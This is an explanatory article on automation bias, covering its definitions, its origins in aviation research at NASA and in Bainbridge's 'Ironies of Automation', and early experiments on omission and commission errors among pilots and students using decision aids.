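# Automation bias: where the idea came from, and why relying on reliable decision aids becomes dangerous

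## What is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for information oneself. When people do this, the aid's errors become theirs. Aviation researchers described it in the 1990s. Others have since looked for it in industrial control, in medicine and among people who use AI systems to write or diagnose disease.

Automation bias typically leads to two kinds of error, and both can happen on a single car journey. A driver is following a navigation device that normally announces every motorway exit in good time. This time it fails to announce one, and the driver misses the exit, although a large road sign showed the destination. Later, in town, the device directs the driver the wrong way into a one-way street, and the driver turns in despite a no-entry sign at the corner.

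The device involved in automation bias is a *decision aid*, which alerts a person to a condition or recommends a judgement or action but leaves the decision to them. An *alert* draws attention to something, such as an approaching exit or low oil pressure. A *recommendation* proposes what to do, such as turning left. Many aids give both.

The driver made an *omission error* by driving past the exit, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The wrong turn was a *commission error*, which means following an aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. In *Automation*, her 1998 final report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka counts both acting on the advice without checking it and acting on it despite contrary signs as commission errors. A driver who never glanced at the no-entry sign and a driver who saw it and turned anyway have both made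 one. A commission error can also be a failure to act. When Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested medical students with false warnings in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the commission error was withholding a safe medicine.

Both definitions apply only when better information was available. If fog had hidden the road sign, the driver would have had nothing to check the device against, and only the device would have been at fault. The word "because" in the definition of an omission error also matters, since people without navigation devices miss exits too. One missed exit is therefore weak evidence that an aid causes such errors, so researchers have to compare people who do the same task with and without the aid.

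### The definition, and some neighbouring terms

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined automation bias in 1996 as the tendency to use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking ...", a wording that Lyell and colleagues still used two decades later. A cue can be an alert, a recommendation, or even silence, if the user expects the aid to give a warning whenever something is wrong. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that saves effort and usually gives a good enough answer. Relying on a cue is automation bias when the cue replaces the user's own checking. For example, a driver who hears "turn left" might turn without glancing at the signs, rather than treating the instruction as one piece of information among several.

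Policy writing now uses the term more broadly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar definition and adds that users discount contradictory information. Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition describes a shortcut in making decisions, which can help or harm. "Over-rely" implies that the person relied too much, so anyone who uses it needs to explain how much reliance would have been right. The 1996 definition leaves that question open, which makes it more useful for anyone who wants to investigate it.

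*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than some standard requires, though researchers dispute what the standard should be. It concerns how people monitor a system, while automation bias concerns how they make decisions. A driver who stops reading road signs for an hour may be complacent throughout, even if the device makes no mistake. An omission or commission error occurs only if the aid also fails. The two are hard to separate in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

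*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *Reliance* is acting on an aid's output, or on the absence of an alert, without checking it fully. According to the review, people's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and trust shapes what they intend to do, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A driver lost at night in a foreign city may follow a navigation device despite distrusting it, because there is no better option. Researchers therefore cannot use a questionnaire about trust to measure how often people check an aid's output.

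*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its example of excessive reliance is a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security flaw, despite having the expertise to do otherwise. The paper lists automation bias as one possible cause of this. People may also rely on a system simply to save time or reduce their workload.

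Some authors use "reliance" in a narrower sense. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) follows Joachim Meyer in using the word only for what people do while an alarm is silent. A reliant pilot assumes that all is well and does not look at the gauges. The paper calls the response to a sounding alarm "compliance". A compliant pilot drops other work at once and attends to the problem. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) swaps the two terms. The wider sense of reliance covers both responses and also suits aids without alarms, such as chatbots.

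### What "90% reliable" can mean

An aid's *reliability* is the share of cases it gets right under stated conditions. In a made-up example, a hospital program screens 100 prescriptions, 20 of which would harm the patient. Each prescription is either harmful or safe, and the program either warns the doctor or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Harmful prescription (20) | Safe prescription (80) |
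|---|---|---|
| **Program warns** | 19 hits | 9 false alarms |
| **Program stays silent** | 1 miss | 71 correct silences |

The program is right in 90 of the 100 cases (19 hits and 71 correct silences), so its reliability is 90%. Suppose a second program warns only when the evidence is very strong. On the same 100 prescriptions, it produces 11 hits, 9 misses, 1 false alarm and 79 correct silences, so its reliability is also 90%.

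Although both programs are right 90% of the time, a doctor should treat them quite differently. With the program in the table, about a third of the warnings are false (9 of 28), but the prescriptions it doesn't flag are almost always safe (71 of 72). With its rival, which warns less often, nearly every warning is correct (11 of 12), but about one in ten of the prescriptions it doesn't flag is harmful (9 of 88). Doctors who never check will make mostly commission errors with the program in the table and mostly omission errors with its rival.

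Overall reliability also doesn't show how common dangerous prescriptions are. A program that never gave a warning would still be right 80 times out of 100 here, because 80 of the prescriptions are safe. A clinic with far fewer dangerous prescriptions, say 20 in every 1,000, could install the program in the table. If the program still caught 19 of the 20 and raised false alarms on the same share of safe prescriptions, it would raise about 110 false alarms per 1,000 prescriptions. Its overall reliability would hardly change, at 89%, but only about one warning in seven would be genuine.

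Much of the difference between such aids comes from the threshold their designers choose for giving a warning. An aid with a lower threshold catches more problems but gives more false alarms. Zuniga and colleagues built four aids that were equally good at telling a real signal from its absence and differed only in their thresholds. The aid with the lowest threshold caught 91% of signals and gave false alarms in 15% of cases without a signal, while the aid with the highest caught 67% and gave false alarms in 3%. According to Wickens and colleagues, designers have generally preferred low thresholds, so false alarms far outnumber misses.

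Wickens and colleagues also tested how the choice affects people who work with an alarm. Their 39 student pilots flew simulated unmanned aircraft, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. One group had no failure alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that the researchers rated 60% reliable. One of these alarms produced three false alarms and one miss, while the other produced one false alarm and three misses.

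Pilots with the miss-prone alarm kept checking the gauges themselves. In quiet periods they spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, against 11.3% for pilots with the alarm prone to false alarms. When an alarm sounded during busy periods, the miss-prone group took about 4 seconds to look at the gauges, and the false-alarm group took 16. The false-alarm group detected only 42% of the failures that occurred during busy periods, compared with 58% for the miss-prone group and 92% for pilots with no alarm. The groups were small, and the alarms were less reliable than most aids in real use. Still, the experiment shows that people can respond to the kind of error an aid makes as well as to how often it errs.

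They do not always respond to it. The 60 students who used Zuniga and colleagues' four aids answered about 97% of the alarms, with no noticeable difference between the aids. The researchers' explanation is that a needless look had almost no downside for the students, so false alarms gave them little reason to change their habits.

### Too much reliance and too little

*Overreliance* means relying on an aid more than would give the best results, and *underreliance* means relying on it less than that. Older papers often call them misuse and disuse. Underreliance has drawbacks too. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

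What counts as overreliance depends on whether one judges single cases or a whole way of working. The definition that Ibrahim and colleagues describe as common includes any case in which a person adopts a wrong output from a system. By that standard, a doctor who lets the one missed prescription in the table go through has overrelied. The same conduct is harder to fault as a way of working, because the doctor would have had to re-examine 72 prescriptions to find the one that the program missed. That may be time well spent if the mistake could kill, but probably not if it would cause a mild rash.

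Whether people get this balance right depends partly on *calibration*, the match between how capable users believe a system to be and how capable it is. Lee and See apply the term to trust, calling it overtrust when it exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. They also describe trust as more or less *specific*, depending on whether it is tied to a particular function or spread over the whole system. A doctor who correctly believes that the rival program is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated about its overall reliability. But the doctor also needs to know that nearly all of its errors are misses to see that the cases it doesn't flag need more checking than the ones it does.

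### Better on average, worse when the aid is wrong

Removing decision aids is not a simple remedy for automation bias, because an aid can improve people's overall performance while making them more likely to miss events it fails to announce. In an experiment that Skitka reports, students carried out simulated flight tasks that included 100 events requiring a response. Some students had only their instruments, while others also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. But the aid failed to give a prompt for six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

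Excessive faith in the aid does not explain the result. The experimenters had told the students that it could fail, and the students underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows the same pattern. They gave 120 medical students nine patient scenarios each, and every scenario contained one prescribing error. The students missed the error in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the error and warned about a safe medicine instead, they missed it in 77.8% of scenarios, even though the researchers had told them always to check the alerts against a drug reference available on screen.

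Suppose the students behaved the same way with software that was correct in nine scenarios out of ten. They would miss about 15% of the errors, compared with 49% unaided, so any hospital that counted errors would want the software. But about half of the errors they still missed would come from the one scenario in ten in which the software was wrong, and in those scenarios patients would have been safer with a doctor who had no software.

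## Where did the idea come from?

Aviation researchers had worried for about twenty years about pilots who relied too readily on their equipment before Mosier and Skitka named automation bias. They called this "complacency", a term first used to sort reports of mistakes. Much of the later research grew out of doubts about whether the term explained anything.

### A code in NASA's incident files

In the mid-1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards, including their own mistakes. But the FAA also enforced the rules of flying, so people had good reason to keep quiet. It therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to collect and analyse the reports. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, NASA also expected the reports to provide its own researchers with a continuing supply of data on human factors,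 the study of how people work with equipment and procedures.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened at NASA's Ames Research Center on April 15, 1976, and received 1,464 reports in its first three months. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, already singled out automation as a source of human problems that people might not fully understand. In one of their examples, radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The warning that should have told controllers their display was frozen also failed, so the screens looked normal.

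NASA's analysts sorted the reports by cause, and complacency was one of their categories. Their coding manual defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead someone to stop being vigilant because they assume, without justification, that the system is in a satisfactory state. Among 32 early cases in which aircraft strayed from their assigned altitude, the analysts listed distraction as a factor 13 times and complacency once.

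To apply such a code, an analyst has to infer a state of mind from an account written after things had gone wrong. One pilot may miss a warning light because the radio is busy and another because he assumes all is well, yet their reports could look much the same. The difficulty has persisted. Aerossurance's *Complacency* mentions the safety specialist Gareth Lock, who has pointed out that a later scheme for classifying the human causes of accidents lists complacency as an adverse mental state without defining it.

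### Which jobs should pilots keep?

In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA Ames turned these scattered worries into a programme of research. Microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of what pilots did by hand, and airlines had strong reasons to do so. Official accounts blamed human error for more than half of aircraft accidents. Fuel was also expensive, and one analysis of a major US carrier suggested that a 3% fuel saving could raise profits by 23%. Wiener and Curry thought designers should now ask which functions they ought to automate, rather than which ones they could.

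They credited the ground proximity warning system, which Congress had made compulsory in 1974, with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, even though pilots complained about its false alarms. But they had also collected examples of accidents in which automation had played a part. In March 1979 a twin-engine Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with a device meant to stop the crew from shutting down the wrong engine in an emergency. When the device senses that an engine has lost power, it turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. A hose in the sensing mechanism had broken, and the device acted on the right-hand engine, which was working normally. The crew then shut down the left-hand engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

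In another of their cases, from December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami was trying to fix a landing gear light while the autopilot held the aircraft level. The autopilot disengaged without anyone noticing. An altitude alert chimed, but the crew didn't detect the descent, and the aircraft crashed into the Everglades.

Wiener and Curry also printed a letter from a flight training manager, who had seen "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these pilots moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, the airline had to double their en-route training time. This is one manager's impression, and a pilot who seems passive on an unfamiliar flight deck may be out of practice rather than too trusting of automation.

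Wiener and Curry's most interesting suggestion was that equipment of intermediate reliability could be "quite insidious", because it would seem highly reliable and leave the operator unable to cope when it failed. They reasoned that people who work with very unreliable equipment will expect failures and become good at handling them, while people with very reliable equipment will seldom need to. They had no data on this and offered it as a question for research. They also wondered whether "smart" alarms, designed to suppress false warnings, would follow logic too complicated for pilots to check, and so lead to over-reliance. Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener, in *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*, drew up further questions from a workshop that brought NASA and the industry together.

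Wiener returned to complacency in a 1981 paper on whether the term was useful for air safety. He described it as a psychological state marked by "a low index of suspicion". He also reported a survey of 100 airline captains in which more than half named complacency as a leading factor in accidents. The survey shows how widely pilots accepted the idea, but captains who blame complacency for a crash are making the same inference as NASA's analysts, usually with less information. Wiener called for experiments, in which researchers could compare how well people watched a system under different conditions instead of diagnosing their attitude afterwards.

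### Bainbridge's ironies

The most influential argument of the period did not depend on operators being complacent. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about process industries, where operators supervise a plant from a control room. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

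Bainbridge's paper followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Strauch recalls in a later tribute, which reuses her title *Ironies of Automation*, that managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems because operator error had been found at a supposedly safe plant. Bainbridge explained that this would not remove human error, because designers also make mistakes, and these can cause serious trouble in operation. Designers who try to eliminate the operator also leave behind every task they cannot work out how to automate, so the operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, often without much support for doing them.

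One of those jobs is to watch the automatic system in case it goes wrong. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance that found even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can watch the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking in what they are.

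Even an operator who stayed alert might be unable to judge what the computer was doing. A computer can weigh too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only ask whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which results to accept, and so faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

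The operator's other job is to take over when the automation cannot cope. Here she described how skill fades with disuse. An experienced operator can change the output of a process smoothly with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators also need a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Some who controlled plants by hand used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no such time to prepare, and does so when something is probably wrong and the job is harder than usual.

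The difficulty can stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Training only partly makes up for this, because no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

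She suggested several partial remedies. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. Where shutting down was cheap and simple, the plant could shut itself down. If a person had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by a method and at a pace the person could follow, even if this was technically less efficient. She warned against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators awake, because they would stop trusting it.

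Bainbridge's argument shifted attention from the operator's attitude to the operator's job. If she was right, replacing a careless operator with a conscientious one would help only a little. But she was reasoning from earlier studies, and some of them tested tasks very different from control-room work. Wiener and Curry had already noted that vigilance experiments mostly tested perception, such as noticing a light, while a pilot who monitors fuel has to compare the distance left, the speed, the rate of consumption and the amount in the tanks. The half-hour limit may not apply unchanged to such work.

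Strauch found that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited the paper by November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry's. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied her idea to their own profession and asked whether its usual remedies of training, procedures, design and automation can make a problem larger.

### Two groups of researchers

Wiener and Curry had observed that designers can automate control and monitoring separately. A machine can control the aircraft while the pilot monitors the machine, or it can do the monitoring and alert the pilot. Research in the 1990s divided in much the same way.

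The psychologist Raja Parasuraman, who had researched vigilance, began to study how people monitor automated systems. In experiments he published with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, people did two simulated flight tasks by hand while automation handled a third, and the researchers counted how many of the automation's failures the participants caught. They called poor detection "complacency". Participants had no recommendations to follow, so they could miss a problem but could not take bad advice.

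Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA Ames, and Linda Skitka, a social psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied how people make decisions. By then, flight computers planned fuel-efficient routes and detected faults, and airlines and safety agencies had promoted such systems as a way to reduce human error. Skitka says the collaboration arose from a concern that the aids might create new kinds of error while preventing old ones. She and Mosier drew on the psychology of heuristics and biases, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had made prominent in the 1970s. Researchers in that field look for the predictable mistakes that mental shortcuts produce. In this view, an aid's advice was another shortcut, and omission and commission errors were the mistakes to look for.

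The groups knew each other. Mosier and Skitka's 1996 chapter, which gave automation bias its usual definition, appeared in a book that Parasuraman had edited with Mustapha Mouloua. But the groups' experiments used different tasks and counted different errors, so the results were hard to compare. A missed engine fault could count as complacency in one laboratory and as an omission error in another.

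### Three explanations and what they predict

Mosier and Skitka proposed three reasons why people might rely on an aid inappropriately. They might want to save mental effort, regard the machine as an authority, or feel that it shares the responsibility. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) developed all three reasons for the US Army Research Laboratory and worked out many of their consequences.

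If people rely on aids to save mental effort, they should look for less information once an aid has offered an answer. They should be most vulnerable to bad advice when it arrives before they have formed their own view. The source of the advice should not matter much, and Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to use a human adviser's decisions as a shortcut in the same way. On this account, automation is special only because it supplies so much ready-made advice.

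The Army researchers had some indirect evidence. They showed students about 200 photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, each for three quarters of a second. About half contained a camouflaged soldier. When students saw an automated detector's result before answering, they were wrong 27% of the time if the detector was wrong and 13% if it was right. In related experiments, the students answered before they saw the result. Afterwards, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the detector's. Even among those who learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers.

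Dzindolet and colleagues took the contrast as a sign that early advice encourages overreliance. But the experiments differed in task as well as timing, since answering a question about a photograph is different from choosing whose score to be paid for. Some students said they felt they ought to earn the reward themselves. The desire to save effort also cannot explain why anyone would turn down a better detector, because accepting it would have taken no effort.

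The *authority* explanation works better here because it ties reliance to people's beliefs. People who think a machine's judgment is better than their own should follow it even when they notice evidence against it, while those who trust their own judgment more should ignore it. Making an aid more reliable should increase reliance only if people come to see it as better than themselves. People should also defer more to a machine than to a person in the same role, and the students' expectations were consistent with this. Although the researchers had told them that their helper was not perfect, they predicted that the automated detector would make about 14 errors in 200 photographs and a fellow student about 46.

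Researchers can test whether people follow an aid to save effort or because they defer to its authority by looking at how they treat contradictory information. If people are saving effort, they never look for this information, so putting it in plain view should prevent many commission errors. The errors should continue if people see the information but discount it because they defer to the aid. Skitka and her colleagues designed a series of written scenarios to test this, giving the aid's information and the other information equal prominence.

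The *responsibility* explanation comes from research on social loafing, the tendency of people to work less hard in groups than alone. A person who treats the aid as a teammate may feel less answerable for the result and make less effort. If so, we would expect people to rely more on an aid when their own contribution seems dispensable or when nobody can tell what they contributed, and to try harder when the task is difficult. In a 1982 experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite, people in groups of nine thought of fewer uses for a knife than people working alone, but the difference disappeared when the object was a detached doorknob, which is harder to find uses for. The explanation also gives a reason to doubt that a second crew member would prevent automation bias, since responsibility would then be divided further.

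High stakes should reduce reliance too. Dzindolet and colleagues even suggested that soldiers in combat might not over-rely on automation at all. They pointed to interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems. That is weak support, because soldiers may switch off a system for many reasons, including false alarms. The accident that opens their own report counts against the idea, because the pilots' own lives were at stake. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending through a valley towards Cali in Colombia. The crew chose the first radio beacon on a list offered by the flight computer, which began turning the aircraft towards Bogotá. The aircraft hit a mountain shortly afterwards.

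The explanations can all apply to the same person. A tired operator who thinks highly of an aid may skip a check to save effort and feel little responsibility for doing so. This overlap makes the explanations hard to test with error counts alone. Dzindolet and colleagues combined them in a single framework.

### From the cockpit to other fields

In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley proposed a vocabulary that covered both groups' subjects. *Use* meant an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* meant overreliance, which could lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* meant underreliance, which often followed too many false alarms. *Abuse* meant that designers or managers had automated a task without enough thought for the effect on the people who had to work with it. This last category covered Bainbridge's complaint, because an accident report might blame an operator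 for misuse when the operator's only remaining job was one that nobody could have done well.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the experiments on complacency and automation bias together in a single review. By then the idea had spread beyond aviation. Dzindolet and colleagues had applied it in military research, where an aid might pick out soldiers in a photograph, and medical researchers were using it to study software that advises doctors. Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment kept the distinction between omission and commission errors. But prescribing differs from a pilot's work because a doctor sees a new case with each patient and does not watch one system for hours.

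Policy writers such as Kahn and colleagues later adopted the term in its broader sense. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems.

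## What did the first experiments find?

Wiener called for experiments on complacency in 1981, and the FAA's medical research institute in Oklahoma City ran an early one. The FAA was in the middle of a twenty-year plan to modernise air traffic control. Computers would increasingly spot aircraft that might collide and alert the controller, whose job would shift from directing traffic to watching the system. The planners did not expect the computers to find every conflict, so controllers would have to catch the rest. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested whether people who had an aid could still catch the conflicts it missed, which they predicted people would do badly.

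### One screen and one job

Forty paid university students, none of them trained in air traffic control, sat at a console built to look like a radar unit. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label showing its altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude because its equipment had stopped reporting it. The Xs were easy to see, but two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path were much harder to notice, because the students had to keep comparing numbers. They had 90 seconds to notice each pair. Half of the students had an aid that flagged these pairs. Over two hours it found 22 of the 24, missing one in the first half-hour and another shortly before the end.

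Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed (two for each of the 20 students). Students without it caught 36 of the same 40. In both groups, every conflict the students missed came in the last half-hour.

Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to grow more dependent as the session went on. The only sign of dependence came at the aid's first failure, when the aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to notice the conflict, compared with 14.1 seconds for the unaided students. At the second failure the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students slowed down.

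The aid was also useful. After an alert, students needed 6.6 seconds to locate the two aircraft. Students who had to find such pairs themselves took 19.8 seconds in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second.

The researchers thought their instructions might explain the result. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job. In their experience, students also took these tasks seriously, often behaving as if they were controlling real traffic. Both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness. The researchers warned that a short session could not show how controllers would behave with equipment that hardly ever failed.

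The task probably helped students notice the aid's failures. Students with the aid still had to look for the three Xs, which appeared exactly where the altitude numbers had been, so they were already looking at the information they needed to check the aid. No other task competed for their attention. The 90-second limit was also generous, since someone who took twice as long as usual to notice a conflict still counted as having caught it. With only two failures per student, the researchers could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

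### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty participants in two experiments flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while automation monitored the system for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed.

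For some participants, the share of malfunctions that the automation detected stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The two groups began to perform differently after about 20 minutes. People whose automation had constant reliability caught only 33% of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught 82%. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly all of the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

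This last result largely explains why the FAA's researchers found so little. People can watch an automated system well if they have nothing else to do, but they do worse when other tasks need their hands and eyes, as is usually the case in a cockpit.

The effect of constant reliability is less consistent with Wiener and Curry's idea that very unreliable equipment prepares people for its failures, because the constant condition included both consistently poor and consistently good automation. Whether the system's performance changed seems to have mattered more than how reliable it was. Participants whose automation became noticeably worse from time to time had a reason to look at it again, while those whose automation never changed could settle into a routine.

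Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. But they measured how many failures people caught, and a low score is not enough to infer a complacent attitude. A participant busy with the joystick and the fuel may look at the automated task less because the other two need more attention. Whether this is complacency depends on how often the participant should have looked, which cannot be determined from the detection rate alone.

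The failures were also far more frequent than any pilot would meet. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this by making the automation fail only once in a session. People with several tasks were again worse at catching the failure than people who only monitored, and they were less likely to catch it late in a session than early. This design is closer to real life because no earlier failure in the session had put anyone on guard. But each session shows only whether one person caught one failure, so measuring the size of an effect takes many participants.

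### The wrong engine

None of this automation gave advice, so it could not recommend the wrong action. Researchers at NASA Ames came across that possibility while testing something else.

Accident investigators had cited the improper use of checklists in several recent crashes, and a computerised checklist could keep track of any items a crew skipped. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared two computerised designs with the usual paper checklist. One required the pilot to acknowledge each item. The other sensed which items were complete and marked them automatically. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine trip of four short flights in a NASA simulator, with four crews using each kind of checklist.

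Shortly after take-off on the last flight, a fire warning came on for nine seconds and both engines lost power. The right engine was in much worse condition. According to Skitka, who later based a written scenario on this flight, the automated displays pointed to one engine and the traditional instruments to the other. The crews had to work out which engine, if any, to shut down.

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) examined the crews' decisions. Three of the four crews with the self-marking checklist (75%) shut down the left engine, which was the better one, compared with one of the four crews with paper (25%). With groups this small, a single crew acting differently would have changed either figure by 25 points. Across both electronic designs, five of eight crews made the mistake. These results are enough to justify a larger experiment, but not to estimate how much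 an electronic checklist raises the risk.

An experienced pilot who observed the flights from inside the simulator rated the crews with the self-marking checklist highest for communication and decision making. Those ratings covered the crews' work in general, and a crew may handle most of a flight well and still choose the wrong engine.

Mosier and colleagues concluded that these checklists encouraged crews to judge the aircraft's condition from the checklist rather than from the aircraft's own systems, and so to gather less information. They drew the same conclusion about crews who carried out emergency steps from memory. This suggests that the problem can arise without a computer, since pilots working from memory have no electronic aid to defer to. With either method, a crew can finish the procedure without looking closely at the engines.

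### A false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and Heers then designed flights that would give pilots opportunities to make omission and commission errors, and published the results in 1998. The participants were professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. They flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400.

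When the automation failed without alerting the pilots, they missed the failure 55% of the time. They were professionals using familiar equipment, so inexperience cannot explain the result. But no group flew the same route without the automation, so nobody could tell how many of the problems the pilots would have missed anyway.

The commission error involved a false warning of an engine fire. When the display that alerts crews to engine trouble announced the fire in flight, nearly every pilot shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them during preparation of five other signs that accompany a real fire. The trade publication Aviation Today reported in 2000 that the same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Without other signs, they said, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

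When the pilots explained their decisions, 67% recalled supporting signs of fire that had never been there. They may have expected these signs so strongly that they believed they saw them, or they may have filled them in later, while trying to explain a decision that made little sense without them. The researchers asked only after the event, so they could not tell which had happened. Either would make the incident reports that NASA had been collecting since 1976 less reliable. A pilot who honestly described this flight might have reported a well-supported decision, and an analyst reading the report would have had no reason to suspect automation bias.

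The result for the fire warning is striking, but it comes from very few cases in which pilots could follow wrong advice. A fire is also an unusual emergency, because a pilot who ignores a real one may lose the aircraft, while a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine can usually land on the other. The same pilots might not accept bad advice about a route or a fuel setting as readily.

### Students with and without an aid

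Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made the missing comparison in an experiment they published in 1999, which Skitka also describes in her report to NASA. This is the flight-task experiment whose overall result appeared at the start. They gave up professional pilots and a realistic cockpit so that they could have some people do the task with an aid and others do the same task without one.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The screen had four parts. In one, they used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another, their aircraft crossed a map, and they had to press the matching button whenever it passed a red or blue marker. A third part showed gauges. If a gauge moved into its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the button for that gauge, or a reset button if all the gauges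 had gone red together. The fourth part showed messages from the aid announcing events and recommending responses, but it stayed blank for half of the students.

The flights contained 100 events, and the aid handled 88 of them correctly. It failed to announce six and gave wrong advice about another six, for example by announcing that a gauge was in the red when it was not. Skitka therefore describes the aid as 94% reliable in announcing events and 94% reliable in its advice. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

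| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong advice | 2.08 | about 6 |
| **All 100** | **88.67** | **83.68** |

The table shows how many events in each group students got right on average. Skitka does not separately report unaided students' score on the six events with wrong advice, but subtracting their other scores from their total leaves about six. They were unlikely to get these events wrong because they received no bad advice.

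Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than those without it on the events it handled properly, about two fewer on the events it missed, and about four fewer on the events it got wrong, for a net gain of five. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, this gain would have disappeared once the aid failed on about 20 events in 100, missing half of them and giving wrong advice on the other half. This is only a rough estimate, because students might well have checked a worse aid more often. Still, the better overall score clearly depended on the aid being right most of the time.

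Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, and those without it missed 3%. (The 41%, which Aviation Today took from the published paper, matches the averages. Skitka's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, which does not.) The scoring partly explains the unaided students' near-perfect record, because any response to one of these six events counted as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. But the same rule applied to both groups, so it cannot account for the difference between them.

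This result differs greatly from the FAA's, where the aid made almost no difference to what people caught. Much of the difference is probably due to the joystick, which kept the students constantly busy with another task. They also had only ten seconds to notice a gauge. Thackray and Touchstone's aided students were slower to notice the first failure but still had more than a minute to spare. With a ten-second limit, the same delay would have made them miss it.

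Wrong advice led to errors even more often than silence did. Students followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six. Nearly a quarter followed it every time, and only one student never did.

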